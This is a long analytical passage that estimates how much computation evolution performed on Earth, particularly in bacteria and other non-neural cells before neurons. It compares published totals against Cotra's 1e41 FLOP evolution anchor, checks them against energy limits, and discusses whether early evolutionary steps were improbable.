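The period before neurons lasted about 1e17 seconds, or 3.2 billion years. If 1e30 cells were alive throughout, they lived for a combined 1e47 cell-seconds, where one cell-second is one cell living for one second. At 1 FLOP/s per cell, that makes 1e47 FLOP, a million times the neural tally. The rate at which the two totals would be equal is:

1e41 FLOP ÷ 1e47 cell-seconds = 1e-6 FLOP/s per cell

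The break-even rate is one operation every twelve days. A well-fed *E. coli* dividing once an hour would go through nearly 280 generations between operations. Even the low estimate for emulating a bacterium, 1e2 FLOP/s, is a hundred million times the break-even rate.

The extra time before neurons accounts for only about one order of magnitude of the difference, and the number of cells accounts for the rest. At 1e2 FLOP/s each, today's prokaryotes would perform 1e32 FLOP/s in total, while Cotra allows 1e25 FLOP/s for all the world's nervous systems.

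### Removing dormant cells

*E. coli* in a laboratory is a poor guide to the average prokaryote, which lives underground and barely grows. *A global deep terrestrial biosphere core microbiome*, a 2025 paper, puts about 90% of the mass of bacteria and archaea in the deep subsurface. Starvation is normal there, according to *Physical and chemical controls on habitats for life in the deep subsurface*, and a generation probably takes thousands of years. Whitman and colleagues had estimated that underground populations replace themselves every 1,000 to 2,000 years on average. *Prokaryotes* gives a turnover time of 6 to 25 days for microbes that feed on organic matter in the top 200 metres of the open ocean.

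Removing nine-tenths of all cells raises the break-even rate to 1e-5 FLOP/s, or one operation every 28 hours. This cut is larger than excluding the two deep habitats would require, because they hold only about 60% of cells by Flemming and Wuertz's count.

Some of the remaining cells are inactive too. In *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023) assume that about 40% of prokaryotes are active at any moment, but they found no reliable measurement for the deep subsurface. If 40% of the cells near the surface are active, 4e45 cell-seconds remain, and the break-even rate becomes one operation per active cell every 11 hours.

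Counting dormant cells as zero probably underestimates their processing. Lingam and colleagues point out that even spores, the toughest dormant form of a bacterium, can sense and respond to their surroundings. A cell's processing might instead slow in proportion to its growth, though nobody has measured whether it does. In that case, if an *E. coli* cell that divides every hour needs 1e2 to 1e4 FLOP/s, a cell that divides every thousand years, nearly nine million times more slowly, needs 1e-5 to 1e-3 FLOP/s. At those rates, the 7e29 deep cells, the planet's least active, would still perform 8e41 to 8e43 FLOP in 1e17 seconds, which is more than the neural tally.

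### Were there as many cells in the distant past?

Using today's population for the whole period probably overstates the early numbers. Lingam and colleagues cite evidence that a few billion years ago, life produced only a few percent as much organic matter as it does now and had at most a tenth of its present total mass.

Early life had fewer ways to get energy. In *Electron Donor Limitation of the Biosphere Before the Origin of Oxygenic Photosynthesis*, Ward, Rasmussen and Fischer describe the arrival of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, and the oxygenation of the air about 2.3 billion years ago, as the largest change in the size of the living world since life began. Photosynthesis needs electrons, which earlier forms took from substances such as hydrogen or dissolved iron. Those substances were scarce in most places, but the new form could take electrons from water.

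Conditions underground may have changed less. *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* cites a suggestion that life below the surface outweighed life above it by ten to one before plants spread over the land about half a billion years ago. The early total of cells may therefore have been fairly large, but with most of them underground, where life is slowest.

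Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that living things have taken up 1e11 to 1e12 billion tonnes of carbon since life began. Over 3.8 billion years, that averages 26 to 260 billion tonnes a year. The present rate is about 250 billion, so the long-run average was between about a tenth of today's rate and all of it. A tenfold reduction in cells is therefore reasonable for the period as a whole, while a hundredfold reduction is severe.

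The next table combines these corrections. Each row includes all the corrections above it, except that the last row replaces the tenfold reduction with a hundredfold one. The figures are calculated from the published inputs.

| Assumption | Cell-seconds before neurons | Break-even rate (FLOP/s per cell) | One operation every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e30 cells throughout | 1e47 | 1e-6 | 12 days |
| No deep cells (10% remain) | 1e46 | 1e-5 | 28 hours |
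| 40% of the rest are active | 4e45 | 2.5e-5 | 11 hours |
| Ten times fewer cells in the past | 4e44 | 2.5e-4 | 67 minutes |
| A hundred times fewer | 4e43 | 2.5e-3 | 7 minutes |

In the last row, 1e2 FLOP/s per cell still gives 4e45 FLOP, or 40,000 times the neural tally. The two would match only if an active bacterium did less than one operation every few minutes, but *E. coli* decides whether to tumble about once a second.

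### How many cells have ever lived

Natural selection works on generations, so the number of cells that have ever lived matters as well as how long they lived. Crockford and colleagues estimate that 1e39 to 1e40 cells have ever lived. This is supported by Whitman and colleagues' older estimate that prokaryotes now produce 1.7e30 new cells a year, which would come to 6e39 over 3.8 billion years.

Dividing Cotra's 1e41 FLOP by the number of cells expresses the break-even point another way, as 10 to 100 FLOP over a cell's whole life. A single update of the more detailed chemotaxis model takes about 100 FLOP.

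A population can account for many cell divisions but few cell-seconds. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles*, a 2019 paper, estimated that each cell divides about five times a day in microbial mats like those that may have covered parts of the early continents. If such mats had covered all the land, their cells would have divided between 7e25 and 1e28 times a day. The upper figure comes to 3.7e30 divisions a year, about twice the present output of every prokaryote on Earth. But at five divisions per cell a day, only 2e27 cells would be alive at once, or 0.2% of today's total. The mats would therefore have given natural selection an enormous number of cells to act on while adding almost nothing to the total cell-seconds. If they had covered only 0.1% of the land, there would have been a thousandth as many divisions.

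The number of cells can also be multiplied by the number of molecular steps needed to make each one. An *E. coli* cell that divides every hour joins about 1.3e9 nucleotides and amino acids per generation. If every cell in history required as many steps, the total would be about 1e48 to 1e49. This leaves out the replacement of worn-out molecules in cells that aren't growing, which may be most of what a deep cell does.

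If one mutation occurred per thousand cell divisions, 1e39 to 1e40 cells would have had 1e36 to 1e37 mutations. Allowing 1e15 FLOP to predict the effect of each one would add 1e51 to 1e52 FLOP, as much as the largest estimate for everything else the cells did. Storing and reusing the predictions would greatly reduce the added FLOP.

### Cells without neurons since neurons evolved

Bacteria kept processing information after neurons appeared, but the last 600 million years add about a fifth to their cell-seconds, which makes little difference to the total.

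Plants and animals are also made almost entirely of cells that are not neurons. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that animals now contain about 1e26 cells and plants about 2.4e28. If each cell has 20,000 genes and a program spends 20 FLOP per gene per minute, as in the earlier estimate for a nematode, one cell needs about 7,000 FLOP/s. If there had always been as many cells as today, animal cells would have needed about 1e46 FLOP over 600 million years, and plant cells about 3e48 FLOP over 500 million years.

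Like the nematode estimate, these figures are probably too high. They are much smaller than the uncorrected total for bacteria. But the animal figure is about 100,000 times Cotra's total for all nervous systems, so her tally omits a great deal of processing even in the animals it covers.

### Counting letters of DNA

Landenmark and colleagues estimate that all the DNA on Earth contains 5.3e37 base pairs. At 30 operations per second for each pair, they get about 1e39 nucleotide operations per second, though the exact product is 1.6e39. If that rate had held for 1e17 seconds, the total would be 1.6e56 operations.

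As in the calculation for one bacterium, the method implies a separate polymerase at every letter, so the rate for bacteria is about 1,000 times too high. Extending the figure into the past is also a problem, because plants hold about two-thirds of the DNA in the estimate and land plants have existed for only half a billion years. Growth matters too, since a starving cell copies very little of its DNA. The count of 1e48 to 1e49 molecular steps avoids both of these problems because it starts from the number of cells that have lived. It is seven to eight orders of magnitude lower, even though it includes building proteins and DNA as well as RNA.

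### Counting messages between cells

Lingam and colleagues asked how many bits per second prokaryotes send one another. They considered only cells in biofilms and multiplied four factors:

- 7e29 cells, which is 60% of Flemming and Wuertz's total
- 6 neighbours that each cell can signal to
- 0.004 for activity, because 40% of cells are active and these communicate 1% of the time
- 1e-4 bits per second for each communicating pair

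The product is 1.7e24 bits per second. They consider the first two factors fairly secure and the other two poorly known. The last factor is a rate from *E. coli* engineered to transmit data. Bacteria sensing a chemical gradient can reach 1e-2 bits per second, which would raise the result a hundredfold.

Over 1e17 seconds, 1.7e24 bits per second comes to 1.7e41 bits. This is close to Cotra's 1e41 only by coincidence, so it doesn't confirm that estimate. The calculation leaves out everything a cell does with a message after receiving it, as well as signals from food, light, heat and poisons. It is therefore a low estimate of how much bacteria communicate and weak evidence of how much they compute.

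### Counting chemical bonds

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, define a "bio-op" as a tiny molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. They divide the power that photosynthesis captures, 1e14 to 1e15 watts, by the energy of a bond and get 1e33 to 1e35 bio-ops per second. Assuming the same rate for four billion years, they get 1e50 to 1e52 bio-ops over the history of life.

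These totals are close to the 1e49 to 1e51 FLOP from emulating bacteria, but they count different things. A bond counts the same whether it breaks in a signalling protein or in a sugar the cell is digesting, and cells use a great deal of energy on metabolism and growth. Lloyd and Reilly estimate 1e20 to 1e22 bio-ops per second for a whole human body, of which the brain performs at most a few percent. By this measure, organs such as the liver and muscles do most of a person's computing. The tally measures how much chemistry life has done, but the argument for treating all of it as computation is weak.

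### Counting light in protein fibres

Kurian (2025) gives the largest recent published estimate in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, and objects that other researchers leave out organisms without neurons. The estimate concerns the protein fibres that give a eukaryotic cell its shape. These fibres contain many molecules of tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Several of these molecules can share the energy of one photon and release it faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. Kurian's group has measured signs of this effect in the fibres at room temperature.

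Kurian assumes that each fibre can perform 1e13 operations per second, that a eukaryotic cell has 100 such fibres, and that eukaryotes contain 465 billion tonnes of carbon, with one billionth of a gram in each cell. From these inputs, Kurian gets about 1e41 operations per second and concludes that eukaryotes can have performed no more than about 1e60 operations in the history of the Earth, but the inputs multiply to 5e41 per second and 7e58 in total. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 1e120 operations. Kurian's main conjecture is that the limit for eukaryotes is the square root of this number.

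The experiments show that the fibres can release light quickly, but not that cells use the light to process anything. If each operation took one ultraviolet photon, the fibres would also need about two million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Lloyd and Reilly wrote their paper after trying to verify Kurian's numbers and getting very different ones. They say the upper bound assumes that all of life's mass-energy goes into computation, although Kurian's calculation for eukaryotes uses the fibres.

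Kurian also gives a figure for neurons, which is more useful here. The paper uses the mass of carbon in animals to estimate that all neurons on Earth perform about 1e25 operations per second, the same rate that Cotra got from counting worms. The agreement is partly luck, because Kurian's inputs imply 2e22 neurons at 1,000 operations per second each, while Shulman and Bostrom counted 1e25 neurons, 500 times as many.

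### Counting atoms

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a 2022 blog post by meanderingmoose, argues that evolution's computation includes everything that affects natural selection, down to the molecules. It assumes one calculation per second for each atom and gives a total of 1e70.

The post's own factors give a much lower number:

1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for other life and the environment = 1e44 atoms

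1e44 atoms × 1 calculation per second × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 calculations

The post gives 1e40 for the number of atoms, which would make the total 1e56. Neither that total nor the corrected one comes to 1e70. The post also puts its result at about 1e30 times Cotra's figure, but the corrected total is 1e19 times that figure.

The rate per atom is arbitrary, and the post itself calls one calculation per second a significant underestimate. Molecular dynamics programs that track every atom usually use time steps of 1 to 2 femtoseconds. At 1,000 FLOP per 2-femtosecond step, one atom needs 5e17 FLOP/s, and applying that rate to all 1e44 atoms would give a total of 5e77 FLOP.

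The post's figure of 1e44 atoms is also hard to defend. Landenmark and colleagues put the mass of all living things at about 2e12 tonnes, which would contain roughly 3e41 atoms, so more than 99% of the post's atoms must belong to the environment. But 1e44 is less than a thousandth of the number of atoms in the ocean, and the post doesn't explain why a simulation should include that much of the environment and no more.

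### Why the totals cannot be ranked

*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) lists several ways to measure a planet's capacity for computation, including the logic gates that someone could build from its matter, the states of its particles and the nucleotides in its living things. These can all be called operations or units of information, but none has a fixed value in FLOP. *Life's Energy and Information* raises the same problem for estimates of how efficiently life computes, which depend on what counts as processing one bit.

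Even for a single brain, the total can vary more than a millionfold depending on what is counted. Lloyd and Reilly get a few times 1e12 operations per second if they count only the information in neurons' pulses, 1e15 to 1e18 if they count the firing of neurons or synapses, and 1e19 if they count the chemical messengers that bind at synapses.

No single conversion rate between units would solve this. Lingam and colleagues cite a rate of 39 bits per second for human speech. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain therefore uses about 3e13 FLOP per bit of speech. A bacterium climbing a gradient acquires about 1e-2 bits per second, and emulating this takes 1e2 to 1e4 FLOP/s, or 1e4 to 1e6 FLOP per bit. Lingam and colleagues' total of 1.7e41 bits would become 2e45 to 2e47 FLOP at the bacterial rate and 4e54 FLOP at the human rate.

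A comparison with 1e41 FLOP therefore has to use the same rule for bacteria and brains. Only the first three rows of the next table come close to this, because all three are estimates of the FLOP needed to reproduce what the cells do. The nucleotide and message totals are the published rates multiplied by 1e17 seconds.

| Method | Unit | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's neural tally | FLOP | 1e41 | Omits all cells except neurons |
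| Emulating 1e30 prokaryotes | FLOP | 1e49 to 1e51 | Treats every cell as a well-fed *E. coli* |
| The same, with the severest corrections | FLOP | 4e45 to 4e47 | Past and active populations are guesses |
| Building every cell that has lived | Nucleotides and amino acids joined | 1e48 to 1e49 | Mostly counts copying and growth |
| Landenmark and colleagues | Nucleotide operations | 1.6e56 | Implies a polymerase at every letter of DNA |
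| Lingam and colleagues | Bits sent between cells | 1.7e41 | Ignores processing inside cells |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Chemical bonds made or broken | 1e50 to 1e52 | Counts digestion as computation |
| Kurian | Operations in protein fibres | Up to 1e60 | No evidence that cells compute this way |
| Atom-level estimate, corrected | One calculation per atom per second | 1e60 | Arbitrary rate and number of atoms |

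## What limit does the energy available to life set?

Life has a limited supply of energy, so it can have performed only a limited number of operations. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, set by physics, and biologists have estimated how much power all living things use. Together, these two figures rule out some of the largest totals. For example, the published rate of nucleotide operations would require about 450,000 times the chemical power available to life. But the energy limit does not rule out totals thousands of times larger than Cotra's.

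### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Having fewer possible states lowers the computer's entropy. The second law of thermodynamics then requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy this takes, now called the Landauer limit:

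E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, the limit is:

1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87e-21 joules

One watt can therefore pay for at most 3.5e20 erasures per second.

The limit applies to erasing information. A computer that never erased information could in principle use less energy, but cells constantly reset their molecules. In chemotaxis, for example, CheZ removes the phosphate from CheY so that CheY can carry the next signal. A FLOP also uses far more energy than one erasure, because an ordinary processor discards many intermediate bits while it multiplies two numbers.

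### How close cells come to the limit

The energy used in protein synthesis is surprisingly close to the thermodynamic minimum. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, treat protein synthesis as a computation that writes a string in an alphabet of 20 amino acids. Choosing one amino acid out of 20 reduces the number of possible states by more than erasing a bit does, so the minimum energy is kT ln 20, or 1.24e-20 joules. A cell uses four molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, for each amino acid. This is 3.17e-19 joules, about 26 times the minimum.

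The ratio depends on which steps count as part of the computation. The cell uses two of the four ATP to prepare the amino acid before adding it to the chain, so leaving out that step halves the energy per amino acid. Including the energy used to make the RNA copy of the gene roughly doubles the four-ATP figure. The smallest bacteria also use over ten times as much energy as the largest for each amino acid that contributes to growth, because most of the protein they make replaces damaged proteins.

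Other processes are less efficient. In a preprint of the same paper, Kempes and colleagues estimate that copying one letter of DNA takes 9.5e-19 joules, 165 times its minimum. They also cite an estimate that synapses use 1e5 to 1e8 times the Landauer limit. The best supercomputers of the time used nearly 2e8 times the limit for each bit operation.

Building proteins is mostly copying, but it shows that biochemistry can work within a factor of 100 of the limit. A strict upper bound on life's operations therefore has to allow for cells being more energy-efficient than synapses.

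### Erdil's estimate from sunlight

The researcher Ege Erdil proposed treating the whole Earth as a computer with a fixed energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt describe his calculation in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, and they extended it during a two-month mentorship project in 2023. The calculation starts from an energy budget of 4e24 joules per year, or 1.3e17 watts, which is close to the total sunlight the Earth absorbs. Ahuja and Schmidt call this figure the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the energy it radiates back, but those two nearly cancel.

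Erdil first converted the energy into bit erasures at 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, and then made four reductions. The table lists the temperature correction first, and its running totals come from multiplying his factors.

| Step | Reduction | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4e24 joules at the Landauer limit for 3 K | none | 1e47 bit erasures |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K | 100 | 1e45 bit erasures |
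| Each FLOP takes many erasures | 100 to 1,000 | 1e42 to 1e43 FLOP |
| Real systems work far above the limit | 1e4 to 1e5 | 1e37 to 1e39 FLOP |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 100 to 1,000 | 1e34 to 1e37 FLOP |

Erdil chose 1e36 FLOP per year, towards the upper end of the range. Over a billion years that makes 1e45 FLOP, or 10,000 times Cotra's estimate for neurons, before any allowance for luck.

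This method avoids the omission in Cotra's count because the energy budget covers every organism, with or without neurons. The starting date also hardly matters. Starting four billion years ago instead of one billion multiplies the total by four, to 4e45 FLOP, or by slightly less because the young Sun was fainter.

However, 1e45 is an estimate, not a strict ceiling. The reduction for inefficiency is a guess, which assumes that life is about as wasteful as the most efficient synapses. If cells work closer to the limit than that, as they do when building proteins, they could have performed more operations. Without the last two reductions, four billion years of sunlight would allow between 4e51 and 4e52 FLOP.

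### Using the efficiency of a human

Ahuja and Schmidt thought that the Landauer limit was too generous. They replaced it with the energy that a human uses per FLOP, which they calculated in two ways. One divides the brain's power by its FLOP/s. The other uses the whole body's power, estimated from a person's daily food, and gives a lower total because the body uses more energy than the brain for the same FLOP. They reasoned that both totals should be upper bounds because a human turns energy into computation more efficiently than the planet does on average, since the air and ground absorb most sunlight without any computation.

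| Conversion | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Human brain | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |
| Human body | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt concluded that 2e40 FLOP should replace Cotra's 1e41 as the upper bound. In their published summary, they describe both human-based totals as conservative upper limits, though they posted it as a draft they had not fully checked.

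Both upper bounds are lower than Cotra's tally of neural computation. All of life must have computed at least as much as its neurons did, so the bounds and the tally can't all be right. The tally could be two to six times too high, which is enough to reconcile it with the bounds, since the nematode population alone is uncertain by two orders of magnitude. But for Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses to be right, it would have to be at least 1,000 times too high.

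Ahuja and Schmidt's stated method gives a much larger total than their 6e40 FLOP. A human brain uses about 20 watts and, on Carlsmith's best guess, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, or 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget, 4e33 joules, yields 2e47 FLOP. Even the lowest brain estimate they mention, 1e12 FLOP/s, yields 2e44 FLOP. Their total must therefore include further reductions, which they leave to a spreadsheet rather than explain in their written report.

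If those reductions remove the sunlight that life never uses, the original justification no longer holds. A brain is certainly better at computing than a patch of desert is, but the comparison now has to be with other living things, including bacteria:

1. An *E. coli* cell that divides every hour adds about 250,000 amino acids per second. At 3.17e-19 joules each, protein synthesis uses 8e-14 watts.
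2. If the whole cell uses roughly ten times as much, it runs on about 1e-12 watts.
3. Emulating its signalling and gene regulation takes 1e2 to 1e4 FLOP/s, which gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per joule.

On this measure, the bacterium gets 2 to 200 times as many FLOP per joule as the brain does. The second step is rough, but the result still shows that we can't safely treat human efficiency as an upper limit for all life.

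### How much power life uses

Life's actual power use gives a tighter limit than sunlight does. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) estimates it from measurements of photosynthesis and respiration on land and at sea. Photosynthetic organisms capture about 2,800 terawatts of light (a terawatt is 1e12 watts), or about 3% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Roughly a tenth of the captured energy, 280 terawatts, becomes chemical energy that organisms can release by respiration. Photosynthetic organisms use 170 terawatts of this themselves, and everything that lives off them uses the other 110.

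Hoehler and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 10% for the captured light, so it is far more certain than the number of bacteria or nematodes. The figure of 280 terawatts also supports one of Erdil's guesses. It is about 1/450 of his energy budget, and he had allowed for a reduction by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Photosynthesis supplies nearly all of this power. If microbes made full use of the main geochemical sources, such as the chemicals that come out of the seafloor, they would get at most 0.035 terawatts, and even less without the oxygen that photosynthesis produces. Life before photosynthesis may therefore have had only a tiny fraction of today's power, although the young Earth's hotter interior could have supplied somewhat more than it does now.

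The next table shows the most FLOP each power supply would allow over the 1e17 seconds before neurons, if all the energy went into erasing bits at the Landauer limit and each FLOP took 100 to 1,000 erasures. The totals are calculated from the power figures.

| Power supply | Watts | Bit erasures | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's energy budget | 1.3e17 | 4e54 | 4e51 to 4e52 |
| Light that life captures | 2.8e15 | 1e53 | 1e50 to 1e51 |
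| Chemical energy available to life | 2.8e14 | 1e52 | 1e49 to 1e50 |
| Geochemical energy only | 3.5e10 | 1e48 | 1e45 to 1e46 |

The first three rows use today's power supply for the whole history of life. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) notes that land and sea now contribute almost equally to photosynthesis but that the balance has shifted over time. Before plants spread over the land, the sea must have supplied most of the total. The long-run average uptake of carbon was between 10% and 100% of today's rate, so the limits could be up to one order of magnitude lower.

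### The power of an average cell

The largest bacterial total, 1e51 FLOP, is ten times the table's highest limit for chemical energy. That alone does not refute the total, because it counts the FLOP needed to emulate cells, while the limit counts the bits that cells could erase. But the total is also based on the assumption that all 1e30 prokaryotes process information as fast as a well-fed *E. coli*. At 1e-12 watts each, they would need 1e18 watts, which is about 3,600 times the chemical power available to all life and ten times the power of the sunlight at the Earth's surface.

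Most cells must therefore use energy much more slowly. Hoehler and colleagues cite several studies estimating that a microbe deep in marine sediment uses 1e-20 to 1e-19 watts, at least ten million times less than the *E. coli* cell. Cells more than 10 centimetres down in marine sediments use only about 0.07 terawatts in total, although they make up a large share of the world's cells.

At 300 K, the Landauer limit allows between three and four bit erasures per second on 1e-20 watts, and about 35 on 1e-19 watts. If a FLOP takes at least 100 erasures, even a cell with 1e-19 watts could perform only about one FLOP every three seconds. That is hundreds of times slower than the lowest estimate for emulating an *E. coli*, 1e2 FLOP/s. Deep cells are cold, which slightly lowers the minimum energy per erasure, but they also have to use the same energy to repair themselves.

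Power use therefore gives a way to estimate the bacterial total without counting cells. If processing rises and falls with energy use, the calculation is:

2.8e14 watts × 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per joule × 1e17 seconds = 3e45 to 3e47 FLOP

This range is almost the same as the 4e45 to 4e47 FLOP that remained after the most severe corrections for dormant cells and smaller past populations. The agreement supports those corrections, because one calculation relies on guesses about how many cells were active and the other on the power life uses now. It doesn't confirm the figure for emulating a bacterium, which both calculations use. If average power in the past was a tenth of today's, the lower end of the range falls to 3e44 FLOP, which is still 3,000 times the total for neurons.

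Even 0.035 terawatts of geochemical energy over the whole period would give 4e41 to 4e43 FLOP, more than the neural tally. This assumes that a starving cell gets as many FLOP from a joule as a growing one. A starving cell could get fewer if it spends most of its energy on repair, or more if sensing is the last function it gives up.

### Testing the other totals

The other totals can be checked by multiplying each claimed rate of operations by the energy per operation. The next table uses energies from the biological measurements above where possible. For operations in protein fibres, it uses the Landauer limit as the lowest plausible value.

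| Claimed rate | Energy per operation (joules) | Power needed (terawatts) | Compared with life's 280 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's nervous systems: 1e25 FLOP/s | 2e-14, as in a human brain | 0.2 | 0.07% |
| Messages between bacteria: 1.7e24 bits per second | 2.9e-13, as in the least efficient synapses | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Protein synthesis if all bacteria grew very slowly: 1.9e30 amino acids per second | 3.2e-19 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
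| Building every cell that has lived: 1e31 to 1e32 molecular steps per second on average | 3.2e-19 | 3 to 30 | 1% to 10% |
| Landenmark and colleagues: 1.6e39 nucleotide operations per second | 7.9e-20, or one ATP | 1.3e8 | 450,000 times |
| Kurian: 1e41 operations per second in protein fibres | 2.9e-21 | 2.9e8 | 1 million times |

The first four rates are physically possible, but passing this test is weak evidence that a rate is correct, because a rate that is far too low would also pass. The third rate comes from the preprint by Kempes and colleagues, who based it on the slowest-growing bacteria and called it an extreme lower bound. They warn that the result could change by many orders of magnitude depending on the size and growth rate of the average cell.

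The nucleotide rate would take far more energy than life has. Copying DNA into RNA takes one or two ATP per letter, and the table assumes one. Even if cells could add each letter using the theoretical minimum energy of kT ln 4, or 5.7e-21 joules, they would need about 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. If the thousandfold correction for the number of polymerases were applied to all life, the rate would still need about 450 times life's chemical power.

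Kurian's rate would require more energy than life has available, even at the Landauer limit, if each operation erases a bit. An operation that erases nothing could use less energy than that limit, but it would still need an ultraviolet photon.

Lloyd and Reilly's count of chemical bonds already starts from the power of photosynthesis, so the energy test cannot check it. Hoehler and colleagues' figure of 280 terawatts falls within the range Lloyd and Reilly assumed.

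### Why energy doesn't limit the cost of a simulation

These limits apply only to the operations that living things performed. Simulating those living things can take far more computation. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget might not be enough to simulate human evolution in full.

Each cell cycle in the whole-cell simulation of the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A took 300 GPU-hours, or 3e8 joules at 300 watts per GPU. If the living cell needs the same power for its size as *E. coli*, it uses about 2e-10 joules per cycle, so the simulation used around 1e18 times as much energy. A computer has to calculate each step of the molecules' movements and reactions, which happen in the cell without any extra energy for calculation.

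The difference can also go the other way. Life spends much of its energy on growth, movement and heat, which a functional emulation of a cell's signalling can skip. The emulation could also store the result of a common reaction and reuse it, while a cell has to carry out the reaction every time.

The energy limit does not rule out the atom-level estimate of 1e60 calculations. Life never had the energy to erase that many bits, but the estimate counts the calculations a computer would do to track atoms. The case against it depends on whether rerunning evolution would require that much detail.

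## Were the steps before neurons improbable?

Every total so far counts the computation on one planet where evolution produced intelligence. If Earth was lucky, reliably producing intelligence by rerunning evolution would take more computation. The steps researchers most often suspect of being lucky include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and cells with a nucleus, all of which came before neurons. Nobody knows how likely these steps were, because the evidence is consistent with success on nearly every suitable planet and with success on fewer than one in a trillion.

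### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Bats and dolphins evolved sonar, which suggests that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, since otherwise we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth. Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that the same reasoning fails for intelligence because of an observation selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they always find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

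Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where intelligence arises on most planets with life to one where it arises on one such planet in 10^1000. Every civilisation in either universe finds that evolution produced its ancestors. It also finds that every earlier step intelligence requires took place, however improbable that step was.

If a step succeeds on one planet in N, a developer would have to simulate N planets on average before it happened. Repeating the step would therefore take about N times the computation it took on Earth. For example, the estimate based on life's power supply was 3e45 to 3e47 FLOP for cells before neurons. If one planet in a million gets through that period, reliably repeating it would take 3e51 to 3e53 FLOP. Cotra's 1e41 FLOP would stay the same, because a simulation that starts with a nerve net skips the improbable step.

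Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence about N. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Our existence is then no evidence about N, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption adds that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails. On this view, someone who knows only that she is one of them should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads.

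When applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes it about 10^1000 times as likely that intelligence evolves often as that it evolves rarely, which overwhelms almost any other evidence. But the assumption also implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist should become certain that they do. Shulman and Bostrom don't decide whether to accept the assumption. Anyone who rejects it has to look for evidence in Earth's history.

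### The argument from timing

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) builds on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than a star burns out, we would probably find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would mostly do so late in their star's life. Carter chose the second explanation and proposed that intelligence depends on one or more hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the star lasts.

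Shulman's slides explain the consequences with locks. Suppose a burglar has an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. If each lock normally takes many hours, the successful burglars spent about ten minutes on each, on average, and had ten minutes left. The times would be much the same if each lock normally took ten years. In general, n hard steps divide the available time into n + 1 intervals with the same average length:

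average time of step m = m × habitable lifetime ÷ (n + 1)

The time left on Earth can therefore be used to estimate n. If Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and complex life can survive for another billion, the habitable lifetime is 5.2 billion years and the best fit is about four steps. Carter assumed that several billion years remained, so he proposed one or two steps. Later estimates range from about four to six, and one analysis could not rule out 12.

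Because of the same selection effect, an early step need not have been easy. Many people take the fact that life appeared soon after Earth became habitable as a sign that life starts easily. Hanson (1998) argued in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the first hard step usually happens early on planets where all the later hard steps also had to fit in the time available.

The timing argument estimates how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. It can't supply N.

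### Estimating the odds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty directly. They took four transitions as given (the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence) and used their dates to infer how long each would normally take. The first three came before neurons.

They assumed that each transition has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete. They started with a prior, a probability distribution representing their beliefs before seeing the dates. For each transition, they gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of expected time, from about five minutes, their rough figure for the fastest bacterial division, to 1e19 years. They then updated these weights with the dates and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which every step finished while Earth was habitable.

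The table gives the probability they assign to different success rates, where success means completing all the listed transitions within Earth's habitable lifetime.

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 1e12 | Better than 1 in 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and eukaryotes | 4.1% | 27% | 70% |
| Life, eukaryotes and sex | 0.56% | 8% | 34% |
| All four | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |
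| Three transitions, before using the dates | 27% | 51% | 84% |

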